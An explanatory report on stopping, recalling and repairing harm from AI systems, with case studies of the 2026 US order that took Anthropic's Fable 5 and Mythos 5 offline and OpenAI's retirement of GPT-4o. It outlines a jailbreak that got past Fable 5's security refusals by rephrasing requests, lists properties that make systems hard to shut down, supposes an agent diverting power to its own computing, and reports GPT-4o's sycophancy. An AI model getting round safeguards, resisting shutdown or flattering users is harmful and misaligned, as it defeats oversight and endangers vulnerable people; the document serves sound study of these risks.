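# Whether advanced AI can be shut down and its harms undone

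## What it means to stop, recall or undo an AI system

An advanced AI system is software that runs on large numbers of specialised computers, and the people who own those computers can normally switch it off. Whether that is enough depends on what the system has been doing. Early chatbots produced text for a person to read. Many current systems also send messages, spend money and change records for their users, and companies have built them into products with hundreds of millions of customers. When such a system causes harm, or a government fears it will, somebody has to decide whether to shut it down and then find out how much of the damage they can repair.

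People use the phrase "reversing a deployment" for three different acts without distinguishing them. Stopping a system means ending its operation, whether for one user, one agent, one company or everywhere. Recalling a model means removing every copy from everyone who can run it. Repairing means putting right the harm the system has already done.

Stopping an AI system, recalling it and undoing its harm are separate tasks, and any one can succeed without the other two. Suppose a dental practice's AI assistant misreads an instruction one evening and emails four hundred patients that their bookings are cancelled. If the receptionist closes the assistant's account in the morning, the stop works, but the patients still have the emails and other practices are still running the same model. If the developer instead withdraws the model from every customer and deletes every copy, the recall is complete,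 but a second batch of emails already waiting in the practice's mail program still goes out at noon. If the staff instead restore every booking by phone but leave the assistant running, the repair succeeds, but the assistant makes the same mistake again that night.

One of those emails might also have disclosed a patient's diagnosis to a stranger, and an apology won't make the stranger forget it. Harm is irreversible when no available action can undo it, or when undoing it would cost too much or take too long to be worthwhile.

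Legal usage of "recall" is looser. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the EU AI Act's definition, which covers any measure that aims at returning a system to its provider or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it. Because a measure only needs to have one of these aims, it can qualify as a recall even if copies of the model survive elsewhere.

### How a model reaches its users

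Developers produce a model by training, a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. The result is a file of those numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Running it to produce answers or actions is called inference. For the most capable models, inference requires racks of specialised processors in data centres.

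With a hosted model, the developer or a cloud partner keeps the weights on computers it controls. Customers reach the model over the internet, either through an app or through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. Customers never hold a copy of the model, so the developer can cut off one account or all of them. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, and each download is a complete copy that the developer cannot switch off.

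An agent is a model that takes actions over many steps with tools such as a browser, program code or online accounts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents that were on the market at the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into smaller ones, choose its own tools and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them.

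The model inside an agent does not carry out actions itself. Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, points out in the study *The Law of Stop* that a model asked to send an email produces only a request. A conventional program around the model carries out the request using credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to computer systems. An operator can therefore make the action fail, whatever text the model produces, by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection.

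Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Any one of these companies could disable many products at once, which makes a broad stop easier to carry out but more disruptive. Outsiders have little means of checking how well prepared anyone is for such a stop. The researchers used public documents and correspondence with developers to record each agent's features, including any emergency stops, and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries.

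### Where an operator can interrupt it

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent. Each halt leaves something untouched, and different organisations usually control the six places.

| Place | What a halt achieves | What may carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No further output | Instructions already issued | Model developer |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent loses a tool | The program may retry or find another route | Company deploying the agent |
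| The server running the agent's program | The program ends | Someone can start it again elsewhere | Deploying company or cloud operator |
| The servers running the model | The model answers no requests | The program, with actions already under way | Model developer |
| The processors | No computing power for the model | Chips that buyers already own, since export controls cover acquisition and not use | Chip maker or regulator |
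| The electricity supply | The equipment on that site goes dark | Effects outside the site | Utility or data-centre operator |

In the dental practice, the receptionist controls only the assistant's access to the mail and booking systems. The firm that sold the assistant, or its cloud provider, controls the program, and a third company runs the model. A complete stop may need all of them to act at about the same time. Cutting the electricity, the bluntest of an operator's options, can corrupt the logs that investigators need to reconstruct what happened.

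None of the six halts undoes what an agent has already done outside its own computers. The messages it sent and the payments it made still stand, and the records it altered remain altered until somebody corrects them.

### Degrees of reversibility

Repair is usually a matter of degree, measured by how long it takes, how much it costs and what harm remains afterwards. A deleted file with a good backup can be restored in minutes, at almost no cost and with nothing lost. Perez gives the harder example of an agent that sells off an investor's portfolio faster than the investor can read the confirmations. The investor can try to reverse the trades, but the process is slow and expensive and recovers only part of the position.

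Another of Perez's scenarios shows why recovery time has to be judged against a standard. An agent in charge of energy allocation diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, and their capacity takes several days to return. An engineer might call that a quick recovery, but it would not be quick for a population with no other source of water. The scenario is hypothetical, though Perez notes that a bloom of cyanobacteria did shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026.

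Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual study of how AI could contribute to catastrophe, argue that failure to recover by some arbitrary date does not show that a loss is permanent. Anyone who calls a loss irreversible needs to explain why recovery is impossible. A harm is also not reversible in any useful sense if recovery is possible only in theory, or only after the people it would have helped are gone.

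Deployment decisions also differ in whether they can be reversed. A developer can switch off a hosted model and later switch it back on, with some disruption to its customers, but it cannot take back weights that strangers have downloaded. When the facts are still unclear, delaying an irreversible release therefore has a value of its own, which economists call quasi-option value.

### Can people simply unplug it?

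One view is that people can stop an AI system because they control the electricity its machines need. Hall's September 2026 article for Scientific American, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, who considers a local cut-off switch "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer reasons that an AI system depends on a good deal of physical equipment, and whoever controls the servers can cut their power or network connection. He thinks such local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a Berkeley centre for AI safety research, suggests building the control into the chips, so that each would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute.

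The opposing view is that a danger serious enough to justify shutting a system down may become apparent only when doing so no longer helps. Nitzberg himself told Hall that people would have to decide when to act, possibly before they had all the information. Vermeer called a worldwide shutdown "an almost impossible thing to do" and added that companies have competitive reasons not to use a switch even where they have one.

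Perez offers evidence on both views from 1,213 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. Perez classified none of these incidents as impossible in principle to stop, yet in 972 of them, about 80%, nothing interrupted the harm. In 340 of the 972, somebody had a means of stopping the system but did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but nobody had the legal authority or the technology to carry it out. Only 35 of those 632 involved systems that acted with real autonomy, and in 30 of the 35 the technology was missing.

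These figures support the unplugging view less than the zero suggests, but they do not settle the matter. A database of reported harms will miss many successful stops that went unreported, and Perez did not count a withdrawal that came after the harm was complete. Two language models did the first round of classification, and they agreed in only about 60% of cases on whether a stop had been feasible. Autonomous systems made up a tenth of the incidents, and many of those were vehicles and robots, so the data support few conclusions about highly capable software agents.

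The 340 unused stops resemble a failure to stop a much simpler machine. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders could have pressed the marked stop button beside them without expertise or permission, but they passed him for more than twenty minutes without doing so, and he died ten days later.

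### When an off switch works

Sienicki and Sienicki write that the simple shutdown argument assumes that people can identify the danger in time, that the dangerous activity lies within components they can reach, and that they can interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. They accept that all three assumptions can hold, particularly for a system with clear boundaries and well-tested procedures.

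*Can't we just unplug it?*, by the safety researcher Oliver Sourbut, lists six properties that make any system hard to unplug: rapidity, imperceptibility, robustness, dependence, defence and expansionism. Sourbut wrote it after officials at the British foreign ministry asked the question in the title. Most of the examples come from outside computing, and Sourbut holds that enough of any one property can make a system hard to unplug.

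People may detect a danger too late if it develops quickly or is hard to notice. A flash flood arrives faster than people can respond, while a latent infection spreads when everyone feels well. With AI, people might not notice a system's growing power, or might notice it but fail to recognise that its effects are harmful. Sienicki and Sienicki describe intervention as a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and acting, in which delay at any point can make a working shutdown switch useless. Their partial solution is to use automatic limits, which can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause.

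Robustness and expansionism make the activity hard to confine. Software engineers work to remove every single point of failure, so that a service survives the loss of a machine or a power supply. Anyone who later wants to end the service has to find and reach all of its parts. Expansionism covers growth and replication, as with invasive species and computer viruses, and both people and programs can easily copy software. Stopping one component therefore may not stop the process it belongs to. Sienicki and Sienicki do not conclude that a distributed system is beyond control, since operators can build in isolation boundaries and coordinate a shutdown across sites. But they insist on judging such arrangements by what could continue after individual parts go down.

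Stopping a system can itself do harm, as it can in heavy industry. Perez describes how operators must shut down a chemical plant in a fixed order, because an abrupt halt may release the heat and pressure that the running process keeps under control. The closest equivalent for AI is dependence, which Sourbut compares to dependence on banks that are too big to fail. An organisation may have the legal right and the physical means to disable a system but no workable substitute for it. The losses from a shutdown also fall on particular people, who have reason to resist it, and Sourbut asks who the "we" in "can't we just unplug it" is. Defence, the remaining property, is the capacity to deter or punish an attempted shutdown, through weapons and cyberattacks or through public relations and legal protection. Sourbut deliberately sets aside whether a system would have its own reasons to use such means.

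Some of the six properties are less remote than others. Developers competing for customers already have commercial reasons to make their products reliable and hard to do without. Sourbut expects dependence to cause trouble first, and thinks emotional attachment to AI systems may matter as much as economic need. Defence and unaided replication rest on more speculative assumptions about future systems.

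### Four questions for actual cases

Perez argues that a stop is as much an institutional practice as a technical device, and that any arrangement for stopping must specify what people can interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence they need, and whose knowledge counts. Four simpler questions about past events cover much of the same ground, as well as the aftermath.

A user, an outside company or a government may notice that an AI system needs to be stopped, but whoever sees the danger often has no access to the controls. In one of Perez's scenarios, an oven overheats under an agent's control while the only person at home is a child without an account.

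The legal authority to stop an AI system and the technical means to do it often belong to different parties. A regulator may be able to forbid a service but have no way to switch it off, while a cloud company may be able to end a program without knowing what the program is doing.

Shutdown time is most usefully measured from when the harmful activity began, since a two-minute shutdown is of little help if nobody noticed the activity for a week.

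Whatever had left the system's own computers before the stop, such as disclosed information and completed payments, could not be undone, and neither could any losses that the stop itself imposed on people who relied on the system.

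## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department forbade Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes Claude, to let any foreign national use its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone less than five hours later, at about ten in the evening US Eastern Time. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the practical effect "a global kill switch". No government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model before. The department lifted the controls eighteen days later.

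### From release to shutdown

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In April, Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to a limited group of companies, warning that it was so good at finding security flaws in software that a wider release was too risky. By June, about 200 firms had access through an invitation-only programme called Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of these firms for defensive work, and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests.

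Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to the reconstruction in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June, during a call with White House officials about another subject, and at their urging repeated it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. How much that conversation mattered is disputed. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

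Officials spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. According to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic ninety minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. The formal directive, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline, while Anthropic's other models kept running.

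The models went offline less than five hours after the directive, about nine hours after the 1 p.m. call, and a little over three days after Fable 5's release, when any danger to the public began. Engineering work may account for little of even the shortest interval, since Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were still discussing the order by phone that evening.

Anthropic refused a government request but then obeyed an order, so the case is weak evidence about what would happen if a developer were determined to defy a government. Neither model did anything to stay online, so it is no evidence about shutting down a model that resists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thought the government's reasons were nonsense but still faulted Anthropic for refusing. In his view, developers should take a model down first and argue afterwards, because a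 later request may have better grounds.

### Why a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

Lutnick's directive required a licence before Anthropic could export or transfer either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. In US export law, that term includes people in the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Releasing controlled technology to them there counts as a "deemed export" to their home country. The directive therefore applied to a customer in Toronto, a Canadian engineer working in Seattle, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

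Anthropic already blocked users in hostile countries, and a few weeks earlier, at the government's request, it had quickly ended one telecommunications company's access to Mythos. A provider can usually check a user's location and a customer's name. Nationality is harder to check, because a French citizen can log in from Ohio, and one corporate account may serve hundreds of employees from a dozen countries. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It might have built one with a few months' notice. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they now needed such controls.

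The government may have wanted a complete shutdown. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report of the evening call, in which Amodei said, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." If the report is accurate, the government used the rule about foreigners as a legal route to a complete shutdown and expected that Anthropic would have difficulty separating foreign users from the rest.

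R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, as they do for goods that inspectors can track by serial number. The objection is fair for software in general, but a hosted model has a chokepoint in the servers that run it. The government could get the models shut off entirely within hours, but it had no comparable way to enforce the narrower restriction it had written.

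The order harmed many people who were not suspected of wrongdoing. Foreign-born staff at Anthropic lost access to models they needed for their work, and Rozenshtein warned that such a control might exclude some of the researchers best placed to fix the problem. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could no longer offer Fable 5 to their cloud customers. Security teams lost access to Mythos 5 while they were using it to find flaws before attackers did. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies, and the US government refused, according to reports that Mowshowitz collected. The ban also covered Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

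### Whether the safeguards had failed

Lutnick justified the order by citing a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said publicly that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government acted reluctantly. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed Mythos's level.

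The best public description of the jailbreak comes from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code containing flaws they had planted, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". Through several manual steps, they then turned its repairs into scripts that tested the patches. Such repairs could be dangerous because an attacker could compare the old code with the new, find the flaw, and attack anyone still running the old version. Mowshowitz, who describes this route, thinks it would not help an attacker much, since most of the work of building the attack would remain.

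Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, called the flaw narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. Anthropic later ran a fuller comparison and found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

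An open letter dated 14 June made a similar case to Lutnick and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported that more than 120 security and technology professionals had signed it. The signatories asked the government to lift the controls and commit to a new process for assessing AI risk. They conceded that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but wrote that "they are not uniquely good at these tasks" (Fortune, 2026). Security experts were already using other models for this work, including open-source ones, which a government order cannot withdraw.

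Supporters of the order had an answer that does not depend on how dangerous the Amazon results were. A commenter on *The Once and Future Fable 2*, an earlier instalment of Mowshowitz's account, pointed out that Anthropic had designed Fable 5 to refuse even innocent-looking security questions, because answering most of them would help attackers as well as defenders. On this view, if rewording a question gets past the refusal, the safeguard has failed, whatever the answer contains. Anthropic replies that it had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak got only harmless requests of this kind through.

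The evidence favours Anthropic on the results in Amazon's report. It is less conclusive about what else the same trick might have unlocked, because Fable 5 matching weaker models on easy flaws does not show how it would behave on hard ones. Mowshowitz proposed taking a flaw in real, unpatched software that only Mythos had been able to exploit, and testing whether someone using the trick on Fable 5 could exploit it too. Anthropic does report that the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the company revised them, and judged them extraordinarily strong.

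Nobody had reported any damage from the jailbreak. Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no such jailbreak that had led to harm. The order was a precaution, so the case does not show whether anyone could have repaired the effects of a real attack.

### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company, by private letter, that it needs a licence for a particular item because of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get it. These "is informed" letters can be issued quickly because they require no public consultation. Kessler told the House committee that, unlike licence applications, they also do not need sign-off from the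 State, Defense and Energy departments.

The regulation concerns specific countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the worry about foreign intelligence some factual basis, but found no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

Critics also doubted that using a hosted model counts as an export, since the model weights never leave the provider's servers. The Bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests its members thought the Bureau lacked this power.

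Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely reply that access leaks the technology itself. Through distillation, a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. But the rules on deemed exports exempt compiled programs, even though engineers can sometimes recover source code from them. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model an export. Rozenshtein offers the government a different argument, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information necessary for building cyberattack tools. A ban on all use would then be justified only if Anthropic's filters could not block such answers, so the legal question would again depend on the dispute over the jailbreak.

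Rozenshtein thought the legal authority for the order was plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was "on very shaky legal ground". No judge ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order annulled but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Existing law was therefore enough to make Anthropic comply within hours, but it remains unclear whether the order would have survived in court. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic would probably have won on the merits, but that suing would have ended most hope of a settlement.

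Amodei had himself argued, in an essay published earlier in June, that the government should be able to block a model that third-party assessment finds unacceptably dangerous, and he named cybersecurity as one of four such risks. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) observed that the government came close to doing this when it acted on cybersecurity grounds after a warning from Amazon. But Amodei had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and there was reason to suspect them here. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Several later bills proposed replacing this kind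 of improvisation with a dedicated shutdown power.

### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. Among other things, they asked what evidence he had relied on, whether models with similar abilities had faced the same test, and who would decide when access could resume (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

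Lutnick amended the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 had few users, and the government could approve them by name. The amended order also avoided the problem that had forced the global shutdown, because Anthropic now had to check users' organisations rather than their nationality.

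On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own platforms, with the three cloud services to follow. The wider group of Glasswing partners, including those abroad, was still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended.

In return, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, though it also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Frenkel and Swanson report that the company also agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards for these and future models. Anthropic separately promised to give designated officials expanded access to its most capable models before release.

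Restoring the service was technically simple because Anthropic had kept the weights, but defenders could not recover the weeks they had lost. Alex Stamos, who says he wrote the open letter, described companies signing backup contracts with non-American suppliers and installing open-weight models because they now saw a government shutdown as a business risk. The order showed how easily a government can stop a hosted model. If many customers did as Stamos described, it also moved some users to models that are much harder to stop.

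Lutnick reserved the right to revisit the decision if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty* noted that he had set no criteria for reimposing the controls and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Other developers also drew conclusions from the order, though they had received no letter themselves. On the day Lutnick partly relaxed it, OpenAI announced that it would first release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners whom the government had approved. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside the administration's voluntary process for reviewing new models.

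## The retirement of GPT-4o and the cost of withdrawing a system people rely on

In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a popular model, from its chatbot, ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many users protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Unlike Anthropic in June 2026, OpenAI was under no government order. It could have kept the model off in August, so the six-month delay shows that user protest can make a withdrawal difficult even when the technical part is easy.

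### Two attempts to remove the model

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original. Staff credited it with big jumps in daily users, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on their preferences. This made GPT-4o engaging, but it was also sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed what they said. An update in April 2025 made the flattery so blatant that people began baiting the chatbot for absurd compliments. OpenAI went back to the March version, which was still sycophantic.

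On Thursday 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o without warning. Some users complained that the change had disrupted their working routines, and others said they had lost something like a friend. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, but Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* dates the promise to restore the model to Sunday 10 August. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that removing models so suddenly had been a mistake.

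GPT-4o came back only for subscribers. From September, ChatGPT could move a conversation about sensitive or emotional topics to another model, whatever the user had chosen. In October Altman said publicly that GPT-4o was harming some users, but promised that paying adults could keep it for the time being. By early 2026, subscribers had to pick it from a sub-menu for every new chat.

OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement on 29 January, fifteen days before it took effect. It said it had improved the personality of its newer models to reflect what users liked about GPT-4o, that only 0.1% of users still chose the old model each day, and that it wanted to focus on the models most people used. It did not give safety as a reason. In internal meetings, however, officials said they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to people who described the decision to the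 Journal.

The 0.1% of users still using GPT-4o amounted to about 100,000 people a day according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, and possibly hundreds of thousands according to the Journal. The percentage is a poor measure of demand, because OpenAI seems to have counted all ChatGPT users, including those on free accounts who could not select the model.

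The retirement applied only to ChatGPT. Other companies' software could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, from which OpenAI has been removing the model in stages. It will remove the last versions on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), more than seventeen months after it first tried to remove the model from ChatGPT. Some people may depend on a model without knowing it. Digital Matters warns website owners that their plug-ins may run on GPT-4o mini, a smaller related model that OpenAI will withdraw on the same day.

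### Lawsuits and petitions

Shortly after the January announcement, a California judge combined thirteen lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed another person. Tech Justice Law Project, which brought more than half of the suits, argues in *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) that GPT-4o was a defective product that flattered people to win their trust and make them emotionally dependent. The group alleges that OpenAI knew of the danger before release, and condemns the company for restoring the model in August and charging for it. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was still training ChatGPT to recognise and respond to distress.

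The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the default model in the most widely used chatbot for much of that period, so the case count alone does not show that it was worse than other models. But researchers told the Journal that it seemed particularly prone to sycophancy.

OpenAI's legal trouble continued after it retired the model. By October 2026 it faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That month eight state attorneys general also sued, accusing the company of building ChatGPT to gain users' trust and then reinforcing their delusions. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states filed separately but coordinated and shared lawyers. OpenAI replied that it had built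 protections for teenagers that many competitors lacked.

Many users believed that GPT-4o had helped them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later encouraged him to repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, feared that removing GPT-4o could lead to suicides. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, and some compared the criticism of the model to old panics about violent video games. Such testimony deserves serious attention, but it isn't enough to determine whether GPT-4o helped more people than it harmed, or whether another model would have helped these users as much.

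### What users thought they were losing

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the first withdrawal through 1,482 unique public English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all the posts, drew up ten categories and sorted the posts independently. About 13% of the posts described dependence on the model as a tool, for example in a business built around its particular way of writing. About 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion, and 6.3% did both. A better model is no replacement for someone who feels like the user who had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui".

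The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so these proportions describe the campaign, not ChatGPT's users in general. Lai also found that about half of the posts calling the change "forced" or similar made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Lai takes this as a sign that losing the choice helped turn private grief into organised protest. But the comparison rests on just 31 strongly worded posts, and people who write that a company forced something on them are likely to mention their rights anyway.

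Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users were setting up their own versions of GPT-4o at home, using OpenAI's programming interface and training them with the original model. Any version that sends requests to OpenAI will stop working when the company closes the interface. A separate model trained on GPT-4o's answers could keep running, but it would be an imitation, because OpenAI has never released GPT-4o's weights.

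In October 2026 a campaigner asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign, describes a proposal to release the finished model as an archive, without its training data or methods. The campaigner complained that OpenAI considered GPT-4o too outdated to keep running but too valuable to give away. Publishing the weights would protect people who rely on the model from another withdrawal, but OpenAI could not then recall it, and its own officials had found it hard to make safe.

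Caswell (2026) reports in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that companies almost never delete a model when they retire it. OpenAI could therefore probably restore GPT-4o if it changed its mind again, but nothing can reverse the deaths described in the lawsuits.

### Losing the skill to manage without AI

People who rely on AI can also lose skills, so switching it off can leave them worse at a task than they were before they adopted it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

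Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI late in 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Each of the nineteen doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suspect that doctors who are used to the software become less attentive and less motivated without it.

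The study was observational, and other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. Zhou also objects that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can greatly affect how many adenomas they find.

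The results with AI switched on are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Chance could explain the gap, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed thirteen doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant.

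Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while their own Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. The Norwegian design is the better guide to what happens after a withdrawal, although several of the less experienced doctors did too few examinations in the last phase to rule out a modest effect. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing. Neither study included doctors who had learned the procedure with AI from the start, who might have much less skill to fall back on.

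### Would anyone choose to switch it off?

Vermeer, the RAND scientist, told Hall that the incentives "are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even one that is easy to build.

Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay from late 2023, explains why people might hesitate. Shareholders, employees and customers know exactly what they would lose, while everyone on Earth shares the benefit, which is a smaller chance of an uncertain disaster. If the shutdown prevents the disaster, nobody can prove that it was necessary. The people in charge therefore have good excuses to wait for better evidence until it is too late. In 2022, for example, NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad because moving it indoors would have delayed the launch. By the time managers accepted that a hurricane was coming, they could no longer move the rocket.

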